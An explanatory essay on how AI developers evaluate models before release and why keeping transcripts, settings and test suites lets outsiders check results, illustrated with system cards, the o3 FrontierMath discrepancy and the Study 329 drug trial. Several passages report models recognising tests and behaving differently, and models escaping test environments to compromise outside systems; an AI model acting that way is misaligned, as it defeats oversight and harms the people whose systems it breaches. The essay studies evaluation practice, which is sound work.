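# Keeping AI pre-release tests and records so that outsiders can repeat and reuse them

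## What is tested before an AI model is released, and what is left afterwards

Companies that build large AI models test each one before they release it. They measure what the model can do, particularly things that would be dangerous if misused, and how it behaves when someone asks it for help with a crime or gives it free use of a computer. They also attack their own safeguards to see whether they hold. The developer then uses the results, and a good deal of judgement, to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which restrictions. Such a test is usually called an *evaluation*, meaning a test of what a model can do or tends to do, with a stated way of scoring it. At release, the large developers usually publish a *system card*, a document that reports the tests and the safeguards.

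Test results can change what the public gets. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had grown so much, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, planned to give only a group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities of its GPT-6 Astra at first. Whether outsiders can check such decisions depends on what the company saved from its tests and whom it allows to see it.

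### Four kinds of test

An ability test measures whether the model can do something at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model, sold with stricter or looser safeguards) reports tests of whether the model could plan the acquisition of a dangerous virus, answer virology questions that include images, and design DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. Such results help Anthropic judge whether a model has reached a threshold. The lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon. The upper one, CB-2, covers a model that could stand in for the few specialists able to develop a new weapon.

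Behaviour tests examine what the model tends to do when it has the chance. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected difficult conversations representative of real use and counted how often the model's responses stayed within its safety policies. OpenAI had picked cases that its existing models handled badly, so the failure rate does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of unwanted behaviour as its predecessor. A model that can deceive, and can tell when it is being tested, could look harmless in any such test and act differently afterwards, as the evaluation group Apollo Research (2026) described.

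Another method is *red teaming*, in which people with relevant expertise try to provoke the failure themselves. Anthropic asked specialists in biology and chemistry to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). Nobody gave a 4, and the biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. To find out why the three chemists disagreed so widely, one would have to see what they typed and what the model answered.

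The last kind of test covers safeguards, which are the refusals the developer has trained into the model and the separate filters around it. Attackers look for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get past these protections. In one test, OpenAI used automated attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. The score means little without n. If attempts were independent, a model that resists 99% of attacks would pass a run of 100 only about 37% of the time. OpenAI ran this test without the filters it uses in production, so the result covers only one of several layers of protection.

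### One evaluation from task to decision

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to know whether its new model is good enough at breaking into computers to need extra safeguards. It has 200 test tasks and decides before testing that if the model solves at least 40% of them, it will not release the model without those safeguards.

Each task consists of a written instruction and an environment. Here, the environment is a small simulated computer with a security flaw and a secret string of characters that a model can reach by exploiting the flaw. A model that reports the string counts as having broken in. The *test suite* consists of the tasks and the code, environments and scoring rules needed to run them.

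The developer next has to choose which version of the model to test. Training yields many, so testers work with a *model snapshot*, one fixed version with a label that keeps anyone from confusing it with a later one. The choice affects the score. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier snapshot without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have made the model look less able than it was. That is sensible practice, but it means that some of the published scores belong to a version that nobody can buy. (A few pages earlier Anthropic states that all the evaluations "in this section" used the final snapshot, which fits only if "section" has a narrow meaning there.)

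The model acts on the simulated computer through a *harness*, the software that presents the task, gives the model its tools (here, a command line), and collects its answers. *Elicitation* is everything the developer does to draw out the model's best performance, including the wording of the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, and the computing budget. The invented developer allows one attempt per task, but the same model might well solve more tasks with ten attempts or a better prompt. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats prompt formats, inference settings, and execution conditions as part of what a test measures.

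Developers sometimes get these details wrong. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the setting listed for the model's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated-business test, from "max effort" to "high effort". Anyone repeating the test from the first version would have used the wrong setting. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

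As the model works, the harness writes a *transcript*, the full record of one test run, with every input, output, tool call and score. The transcript might be a few lines long for a chatbot answering a quiz question, but it may cover hundreds of steps for a model trying to break into a computer, as the model looks around, runs a command, reads the error and tries something else. The invented developer ends up with 200 transcripts.

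A *grader* then decides whether each answer counts as a success. Here the grader is a short program that compares the reported string with the correct one, but it can also be a person with a scoring sheet or another AI model. Graders sometimes reject good answers and accept bad ones. Anthropic acknowledged that the automatic scoring in its DNA-screening test could reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would not yield a functioning virus, and plans to drop the test.

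The invented model solves 68 of the 200 tasks (34%). That is 12 fewer than the limit of 80 tasks (40%), and chance could partly explain the gap. The developer releases the model without extra safeguards.

Release decisions seldom follow mechanically from test scores. Fable 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two virus-acquisition tasks, where Anthropic had set the cutoff at 0.80. It scored 0.58 on the virology questions, where human experts averaged 0.221. On the DNA-screening test, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and even the lower level of concern required all ten. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the CB-1 threshold and released it with the biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5. Anthropic had treated earlier models as over the threshold out of caution, so a score of 0.79 would very likely have led to the same release. A reader who sees only the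 scores and the cutoff could easily misunderstand the reasoning.

The invented developer also bases a claim on its score. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposes asking what someone claims about the system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The developer claims that its model needs no extra safeguards against misuse by hackers, and it tested the model on 200 simulated computers. The score of 34% doesn't show that those computers resemble the ones a criminal would attack, or that 40% is the right limit. If the developer had reasons for believing both, they are only in somebody's notes.

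### What remains, and how much of it the public sees

By the end of the evaluation, the developer has a lot of material, but a system card typically includes only a small part of it.

| What exists | In the 200-task example | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and scoring rules | 200 instructions, each with its secret string | A description, perhaps a sample |
| Code and environments | The harness and 200 simulated computers | Little, unless the suite is public |
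| Settings | Snapshot, prompt, tools, attempts, budget | Some of them |
| Transcripts | 200 full logs | A few excerpts at most |
| Scores | 200 passes and failures | The total: 34% |
| Notes | Remarks on broken tasks and odd runs | Very little |
| Decision | Who approved release, when and why | The outcome and a summary of the reasons |

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, but it covers so many tests that it describes each one only briefly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail to judge whether its conclusions hold more generally and whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

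Anthropic reported in a recent system card that in 43% of the transcripts from one set of behaviour tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company had given little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the published results make it look safer than it is. The 43% figure doesn't show whether this happened, but the transcripts, which Anthropic has, would at least show which choices were involved.

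Comparing one card with the next is hard for a similar reason. Anthropic updated its virology question test in 2026 and reran older models on it. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56, but on the new version Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful, which seems fair for judging weapons risk. Still, someone who took one score from an old card and one from a new card could get the order of the two models backwards. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

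The material in the table includes a test suite and a due-diligence record, which serve different purposes. Once the invented developer has its 200 tasks working, it can run them on next year's model, and so can anyone it gives a copy to. The *due-diligence record* is the file showing what the developer tested before release, what it found, what it decided, who made the decisions and why. It covers one snapshot of the model at one time. The transcripts belong in this record because they show what that particular model did. An outsider needs the suite to test the next model and the record to check, line by line, how the developer arrived at 34%.

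### Who else wants the material

A *third party* is a person or body outside the developer, and third parties differ a good deal in what they are after.

Specialist evaluators, such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most advanced models, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, want to test the model themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names both as partners. Evaluators need access to the model, preferably in several versions, and enough inside information to understand what they are testing. Apollo Research argues that models' awareness of being tested makes it necessary to examine their internals as well as their answers. Evaluators often get less than they need. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes limited access, limited information and little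 time.

Government institutes do similar work. A guest on a Lawfare podcast described an AI safety institute as a government-backed scientific office that, in most countries, is not a regulator. Such an office can test and advise but usually cannot compel developers to act, and it most needs access to the version of the system that the public will get. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a problem in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's assurance that the problem was fixed.

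An auditor's first concern is whether the company did what it said it would do. Brundage and colleagues define the job as using non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. That information includes records of how the company made its decisions, and interviews with staff. At the invented developer, an auditor would want to know who set the limit at 40%, and whether they set it before or after they saw the 34%. In comments gathered for *AI System Documentation* (2024), part of a report by the US government agency NTIA, the accounting firm PwC said that for an audit it would need, among other things, test results from the whole of development and a description of the company's governance. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Illinois will require the largest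 developers to commission independent audits from 2028, so demand for this work will grow.

Academic researchers who want to reproduce results and build on them need the test suite and the transcripts. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the security researcher Thorsten Holz gave a recent example of what happens without them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this, but pointed out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

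Customers, investors, insurers and policymakers need a conclusion they can rely on from someone with no stake in the answer. They mostly do not want to run tests themselves. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that a market for insuring against catastrophic AI risks is hard to start because insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging those risks. An insurer pricing a policy for the invented developer would probably never open any of the 200 transcripts, but it would want to know that someone competent and outside the developer's control had read them.

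## The argument for keeping tests and letting outsiders use them

The case for keeping pre-release tests, and for letting outsiders use them, depends on six claims:

1. Developers base release decisions on test results.
2. Nobody can tell from a score alone which choices produced it.
3. Developers make mistakes, and they gain when a result comes out well.
4. Outsiders who repeat tests or reread the records find errors that insiders missed.
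5. Outsiders can do this only if the material survives and they can get at it.
6. The benefits exceed the costs.

Some parts of the argument are better supported than others. Hardly anyone disputes that a score depends on choices the reader can't see, but whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks is largely a matter of judgement.

### How much depends on the tests

In 2025, twelve leading AI companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do about the results. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies use many of the claims in these frameworks to justify releases. (NeurIPS is one of the largest machine-learning conferences.) The paper distinguishes descriptive claims, such as "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts",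 from normative judgements, such as "our model is safe enough to release". A developer needs further reasons to get from the first claim to the second.

The link between test scores and release decisions can be loose. Anthropic would very likely have released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same safeguards if its virus-acquisition score had fallen just below the cutoff. Checking such scores for errors of a point or two therefore seems a waste of effort, but a large error could still mislead the people making the decision. When the scores don't settle the matter, the decision rests on something else, such as a manager's opinion of what attackers can already find online. To check that, an outsider needs the due-diligence record more than the test suite.

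### What a score leaves out

The research institute Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The computing budget also affects scores. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of a set of visual puzzles within the organisers' spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). About half that gain would have taken the invented developer's model from 34% to its limit of 40%.

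Readers could allow for such choices if developers published them. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that developers disclose least when the stakes are highest, which they call "evidential inversion". Researchers who report a score on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, usually release their code and trained model, and everyone uses the same test images. A developer that reports how many harmful prompts its model refuses often gives only the summary figure. When it reports that outside experts found the model gave no dangerous level of help with weapons, it typically describes the finding in prose, without the protocol or the reasons for the threshold. When it concludes that a model poses little risk to society as a whole, it often gives no method that anyone could trace.

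They also cite as evidence the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on disclosing information about their models. No major developer adequately reported the overlap between its training data and its tests. Readers therefore cannot judge *contamination*, the presence of test material in a model's training data, which makes the model's test scores misleading.

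The ranking of claims by reproducibility is the paper's own assessment. Vishwarupe and colleagues did not take a sample of published claims and try to reproduce them, which would be a better test. The index measures disclosure in general, and a company could disclose a great deal and still omit the one setting that somebody needs. Part of the pattern also has an innocent explanation, because a test of weapons knowledge is more dangerous to publish than a photograph of a dog. (The paper proposes three tiers of disclosure, with confidential review for dangerous material.)

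Still, the paper's main example, Claude Mythos Preview, is hard to dismiss. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for the model, and the UK's AI Security Institute published its own evaluation. The paper treats this as the most cooperative disclosure so far, but Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders cannot reproduce the safety claims.

### Mistakes and interests

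Developers find some of their own errors, such as the wrong setting in Anthropic's system card and OpenAI's misconfigured HealthBench test. Outsiders are more useful for finding errors that the developer has little wish to find. Brundage and colleagues argue that third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-checking in other industries.

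Developers have reason to overlook different errors on different tests. A company that wants to advertise its model's mathematical ability benefits from a high score, and can get one by giving the model a large computing budget. On a test of whether the model can help with cyberattacks, a low score makes release easier, and the company can get one by allowing few attempts or writing a careless prompt. Neither requires dishonesty, because people tend to look for a bug when a result is unwelcome and are more likely to move on to the next test when they get the result they hoped for.

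### OpenAI's o3 and its mathematics score

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI, which had created FrontierMath, ran the test itself and published its results on 18 April. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the model scored closer to 10% in Epoch's test.

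A score of a quarter on OpenAI's 180 problems means 45 correct answers, and a tenth on Epoch's 290 means 29. If the two sets were equally hard, chance would almost never produce a gap that wide. The notes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* list three possible reasons for the gap: a more powerful harness at OpenAI, more computing there, or the change of problems.

The model had also changed. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released was a different model from the one it had demonstrated in December. On the same set of visual puzzles, the December model had scored 76% and 88% at two computing budgets, while the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one. At medium, the released model failed to return seven of the 100 answers, which ARC Prize counted as wrong, but it would have scored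 only 60% even if all seven had been right. A weaker model may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the December version's computing budget is not available in the released one, and that it had trained the earlier model on 75% of the puzzle dataset.

The effect of each change is harder to determine for FrontierMath. If the later set contained all 180 earlier problems, and o3 solved 45 of those and none of the 110 new ones, it would still have scored 15.5%. On that assumption, the new problems cannot explain the whole gap. With a list of the problems o3 solved in December, outsiders could compare the two runs on the problems they share instead of relying on this assumption. Epoch took no part in OpenAI's run and could only list possible explanations. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* likewise could offer only a guess, based on OpenAI's announcements,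 about how much extra help the model had received.

OpenAI's figure was real. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a lot of computing for each answer, and OpenAI's published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, as Gülen (2025) noted. Epoch showed that the headline score did not describe the product people could use. That is a useful correction, though it concerned a mathematics test and not a decision about whether a model was safe to release.

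Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems, owned them, and had access to all the solutions except those to a holdout set of 50. This does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but the holdout set allows a check, because a model trained on the other solutions should do noticeably worse on those 50.

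Epoch learned all this from a fresh test of its own design, not by repeating OpenAI's. A faithful repeat, with the December model and the December budget, would probably have given about 25% again, and customers would have learned nothing about the product. Fresh tests can also cover dangers that the developer never thought of, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria instead of merely confirming a company's approach. So if outsiders had time for only one test, a fresh one would often be the better choice. But if its result disagrees with the developer's, they can't explain the difference unless the developer kept the details of its own run. Epoch's test was also only partly fresh, since Epoch already had several hundred problems and writing new ones would have taken far longer.

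Another objection is that repeating a bad test repeats its error. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in a June 2026 update, correcting 135 and removing 12. Identical scores from OpenAI and Epoch in 2025 would therefore have been no evidence that the answer key was right. Repeating a test can also mislead if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, because it could give the same reassuring result every time.

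Repeating a test therefore checks whether the developer ran and reported it correctly. To find out whether the test measures what it should, somebody has to examine the questions and answers, which requires access to them. On one public FrontierMath problem, several models answered 281718171540, which was correct for the question as Epoch had misstated it. Anyone who noticed that several models gave the same "wrong" number would have had good reason to reread the question.

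### Study 329

One drug trial shows what outsiders can do with the original records. Between 1994 and 1998 SmithKline Beecham, later GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, in 275 adolescents with major depression. For eight weeks, each patient took either paroxetine, an older drug called imipramine, or a placebo. The 2001 journal article on the trial described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective". In 2002 doctors in the United States wrote more than two million prescriptions for it for children and adolescents, according to New York attorney general figures cited in *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015).

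In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial and concluded that paroxetine was neither effective nor safe for these patients. They reversed the original conclusion on effectiveness without finding any significant error in the main data. They followed the protocol, the plan the company wrote before the trial, which named two main and six secondary measures of success. On a depression scale from 0 to 52, patients on paroxetine improved by 10.7 points and patients on placebo by 9.1. The 1.6-point difference was well below the 4 points that the protocol treated as meaningful, and chance could easily explain it.

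The article's only significant results came from four measures that were not in the protocol. According to the company's report on the trial, they were in an analysis plan made about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for documents that would confirm this but never got them. An auditor asking when the invented AI developer set its 40% limit would need the same kind of proof.

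To reassess side effects, Le Noury and colleagues had to go back to the words that the trial's doctors had originally used, because the company had mostly filed suicidal behaviour under "emotional lability" and the article left out any side effect that occurred in fewer than 5% of patients. They then classified the events again without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

| | Journal article | Company's report | Re-analysis |
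|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, paroxetine (of 93) | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| The same, placebo (of 87) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All side effects, paroxetine | 265 | 338 | 481 |
| All side effects, placebo | 207 | 277 | 330 |

The placebo count rose too, so the ratio between the groups changed less than the totals did. By the new count, patients on paroxetine had about 1.4 times as many side effects as patients on placebo, compared with 1.2 times in the article. The kind of side effect matters more than the total. The article had grouped psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group. When psychiatric events were counted separately, there were 103 on paroxetine and 24 on placebo.

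Problems with the study were apparent even without these records. In 2002 a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that the study should count as a failed trial, and Sasich (2015) pointed out in *Paroxetine and Study 329* that the FDA had stated on its website in 1998 that nobody had shown paroxetine to be safe and effective in children. The re-analysis added a much fuller account of the harms and a public dataset that other people could use to check it.

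The re-analysts had interests of their own. One had been an expert witness against GSK in cases about paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another for work on a class action over Study 329. GSK denied that the original article was false or misleading. Epoch AI also had an interest in the o3 case, because OpenAI had funded its test. The argument for outside access depends on people with different interests being able to look at the same material, which is partly why Le Noury and colleagues published their data. It would help if outsiders were impartial, but they don't have to be.

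Finding an error does not oblige anyone to correct it, whether in medicine or in AI. The journal did not attach an expression of concern to the article until September 2025, ten years after the re-analysis and shortly after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). A judge later dismissed the suit (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*).

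### Whether the material survives, and who can reach it

The re-analysis of side effects was possible because GSK still had about 77,000 pages of patient forms and, after negotiation, agreed to show them. Le Noury and colleagues had to read the forms through a remote desktop that showed one page at a time, and they could not print anything. They spent about a thousand hours on the forms of 93 patients and never got to the other 182. At least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms they did read. In one form, a sheet marked pages 114 to 223 as absent but gave no reason.

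Nobody can repeat a test on an AI model that its developer has withdrawn, whereas a patient's form from a drug trial can be as informative after twenty years as on the day the doctor filled it in. Outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's December 2024 run of o3 on the version that went on sale, even with the same settings, because the two versions were different.

Saved answers can make up for part of this. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two of the hardest FrontierMath problems. The grader for one problem was wrong, so Epoch regraded the models' saved answers. The other problem's question was wrong, which made the saved answers useless, so Epoch had to run every model that had scored over 10% on the corrected problem. If one of those models had no longer been available, its score would have stayed uncertain.

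Outsiders can find errors without the developer's material, because they can test any product on sale. Epoch needed nothing from OpenAI to get its 10% figure. But without the records, outsiders cannot establish what the developer tested before release or what it knew when it made the decision.

### Benefits and costs

Kept tests are useful for comparing models over time as well as for catching errors. ARC Prize could show how far the released o3 fell short of the December version because it still had the same puzzles. When Epoch AI raised the computing limit on FrontierMath tenfold in November 2025, it had to rerun a selection of recent models to keep their scores comparable. Researchers can also use old runs to answer new questions. To estimate what share of FrontierMath problems the models of the time could solve at all, Epoch pooled its accumulated runs, including 52 of various models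 from its public results and 16 that OpenAI had carried out and Epoch had graded. It concluded that the share was probably less than 70%. Such reuse works only while the test remains a useful measure, which can be a short time.

Accident investigators would benefit too. Suppose the invented developer's model breaks into a hospital's network a year after release. Investigators will want to know whether it tried the same technique in testing, and whether anyone noticed. The score of 34% won't help them, because it counts only successes and the model may have used the technique in a task it failed. The answer would be in the 200 transcripts. Testers can't know what a later investigator will look for, which is a good reason to keep full transcripts and not just summaries. In Study 329, the company's categories obscured evidence of suicidal behaviour that was in the doctors' original wording.

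The most obvious objection is cost, though storing text is cheap. Epoch limits each attempt at a FrontierMath problem to a million tokens, which are pieces of words averaging about four characters in English. If a model used the full limit on all 290 problems, the transcripts would take up a little over a gigabyte, which fits on a memory stick. Simulated computers take more space, but people's time is usually the larger expense. Somebody has to explain the files, remove private data, keep old code working and answer questions. The Study 329 team exchanged more than 250,000 words of email over two years.

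Vishwarupe and colleagues expect a similar imbalance in their own proposal. Listing a paper's safety claims and the evidence for them might take its authors several hours, but confidential review needs secure facilities and legal agreements, so they would limit it to five papers per conference at first. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already accept such burdens when they let financial auditors or potential buyers examine their accounts.

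There are no good figures for the total benefit, so nobody can simply subtract the expense from it. Storage costs so little that a developer should keep the transcripts and settings of every test it used in a release decision. Supporting outsiders is worth a lot of staff time if the decision concerned whether the model could help with biological weapons, but very little if the test only measured vocabulary.

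A developer's lawyers might also worry that records can end up in court. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges. Retraction Watch reported that the allegations included illegally marketing Paxil for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading article about Study 329. According to Doshi, the gap between the company's claims and what others saw in the data was an important element of the criminal charges. An AI company that has to keep everything might therefore tell its staff to write less down, or to skip a test that could produce an awkward result.

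The worry about lawsuits is reasonable, but records can also protect a developer that did careful work and has to prove it. Brundage and colleagues recommend *safe harbours*, which are legal protections for good-faith safety research and auditing, on condition that auditors follow established good practice. These protections would have to be narrow, because a company that could never be liable for what its tests revealed would have less reason to act on the results. They also would not help with tests that a developer decides not to run. A duty to keep records applies only to work that has been done, so it would need to come with a duty to carry out certain tests. It is unknown how much the fear of lawsuits already affects testing at AI companies.

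## Four ways to check or reuse a test

Someone who obtains the tests and records a developer has kept can use them in four ways. *Re-scoring* means grading the stored transcripts again without running the model. *Re-running* means running the same test suite again on the same model. *Rebuilding* means writing the test again from its description and running the new version on the same model. *Reuse* means running the original suite on a different or later model. Each needs different material and catches different mistakes, though people often call all four "reproducing" a result.

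### What each check can find

Re-scoring usually takes the least work, because it requires only the transcripts and the scoring rules. Suppose the invented developer's grader accepts a secret string only if it matches exactly, and in 12 runs the model found the string but put a full stop after it. Re-scoring those runs as successes would raise the score from 34% to 40%, the developer's limit.

Changing the scoring rule can have a much larger effect. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, falls from 93.18% to 55.56% if refusals count as failures. Anyone with the stored answers can calculate both figures. The lower one matters to a customer who wants answers, but it would badly understate what the model might do for someone who got past its safeguards.

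Re-scoring cannot repair anything that went wrong before the model answered, as Epoch AI found with its faulty FrontierMath question.

Re-running a test requires much more: the suite, the harness, the settings, access to the same snapshot and money for computing. It can show that the developer had a lucky run, reported the best of several runs, or used different settings from the ones it published. The harness must be the same because changing it can change the score. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000, so few outsiders would repeat them without a strong reason.

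A re-run also repeats any fault in the suite, such as a configuration error that makes 30 of the 200 simulated computers impossible to break into.

Someone who rebuilds the test writes new tasks and code, so they don't copy that error. The model also cannot have seen the new tasks in training. If the rebuilt test gives a similar score, that is better evidence than a successful re-run that the result reflects general hacking ability and not something peculiar to the original 200 computers. A different score is hard to interpret because so much has changed at once. Epoch's check of o3 had this problem, and the model had changed as well. Rebuilding also keeps the test's basic idea, so if small simulated computers are a poor stand-in for a hospital's network, the rebuilt test will be too.

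Reuse shows how models differ, assuming the old score is correct. It can still expose a bad task by accident. If a much stronger model solves 189 of the 200 tasks, somebody should check whether the other 11 are possible.

| Check | Material needed | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | Transcripts, scoring rules | Wrong answer key, faulty grader, miscounting, a misleading scoring rule | Wrong settings, an unlucky run, badly written tasks |
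| Re-running | Suite, harness, settings, same snapshot | Lucky or selected runs, misreported settings, faults in the developer's own installation | Faults in the suite, which the new run repeats |
| Rebuilding | A full description, same snapshot | Coding errors, contamination, results that depend on the particular tasks | A mistaken idea of what to test; the cause of any disagreement |
| Reuse | Suite, harness, earlier scores and settings, another model | Changes from one model to the next, some broken tasks | Errors in the earlier score |

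### Names in other fields, and the ACM's badges

The standard scientific terms are *repeatability*, *reproducibility* and *replicability*, but fields use them inconsistently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, calls a result repeatable if the same team can get it again with the same setup. If a different team can get it, the result is reproducible when they use the original setup and replicable when they use their own. Until 2020, the ACM used "reproducible" and "replicable" the other way round.

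Under the current definitions, the hypothetical developer tests repeatability when it runs its 200 tasks twice. An outsider tests reproducibility by re-running those tasks and replicability by rebuilding them. The definitions have no matching term for reuse, because reuse changes the thing being measured.

The US National Academies draw this distinction differently. They define reproducing a result as getting it again from the same data and code, and replicating it as doing a new study with new data. Re-scoring with the original grader is clearly reproduction. Re-running fits neither definition neatly, because the code and tasks are old but the model's answers are new. A law or contract that requires "reproducible" tests could therefore mean anything from handing over a spreadsheet to giving outsiders the model, unless it specifies which check is required.

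The ACM also awards badges to papers for their *artefacts*, meaning the code, data and other material behind the results. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend the scheme as a model for AI safety claims because it separates whether the material is available, whether reviewers have examined it, and whether somebody has validated the results. A paper can earn the badge for availability even if nobody has tried to run its code. Authors can show proprietary material to reviewers without publishing it, so a confidential test could earn a badge for review but not for availability. For validated results, the ACM distinguishes between teams that used the authors' material and teams that did not, which is roughly the difference between re-running a test and rebuilding it.

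For validation, the ACM asks that results agree within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, and any differences must not change the paper's main claims. For an AI test, somebody has to work out that tolerance.

### When two results agree

Suppose an outsider re-runs the invented developer's test and the model solves 84 of the 200 tasks (42%), where the developer reported 68 (34%). The new score is above the 40% limit, so the difference could change the release decision. But the difference might be due to chance, because models choose their words partly at random and can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

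Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. If the model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.34 \times 0.66}{200}} \approx 0.0335$$

or about 3.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 27% to 41%. It includes the 40% limit, so the developer cannot rule out that the model would solve 40% of all tasks of this kind. (In reality nobody draws tasks at random. People write the ones they can think of, so the interval is probably too optimistic.)

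This uncertainty has two sources: which tasks happened to be in the test, and how lucky the model was on the day. Write $p_i$ for the chance that the model solves task *i* on any one run. Miller's formula for splitting the variance, which is the square of the standard error, then becomes

$$SE^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \mathrm{mean}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{n}$$

where the first term comes from the choice of tasks and the second from luck. Suppose that the model always solves 40 of the 200 tasks, never solves 104, and solves the other 56 half the time. It will solve 68 on average, as before. The first term is then 0.154 and the second 0.070, so the choice of tasks accounts for more than two-thirds of the variance.

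A re-run uses the same tasks, which leaves only luck to make the two scores differ. All of it comes from the 56 uncertain tasks. The standard error of the difference between two runs is

$$SE_{\text{same tasks}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{2\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)} = \frac{\sqrt{2 \times 56 \times 0.25}}{200} \approx 0.026$$

and in 95% of cases the two scores should be no more than about 5 points apart. Somebody who wrongly treated the runs as independent samples would use

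$$SE_{\text{independent}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2} \approx \sqrt{2} \times 0.0335 \approx 0.047$$

and would accept a gap of up to about 9 points.

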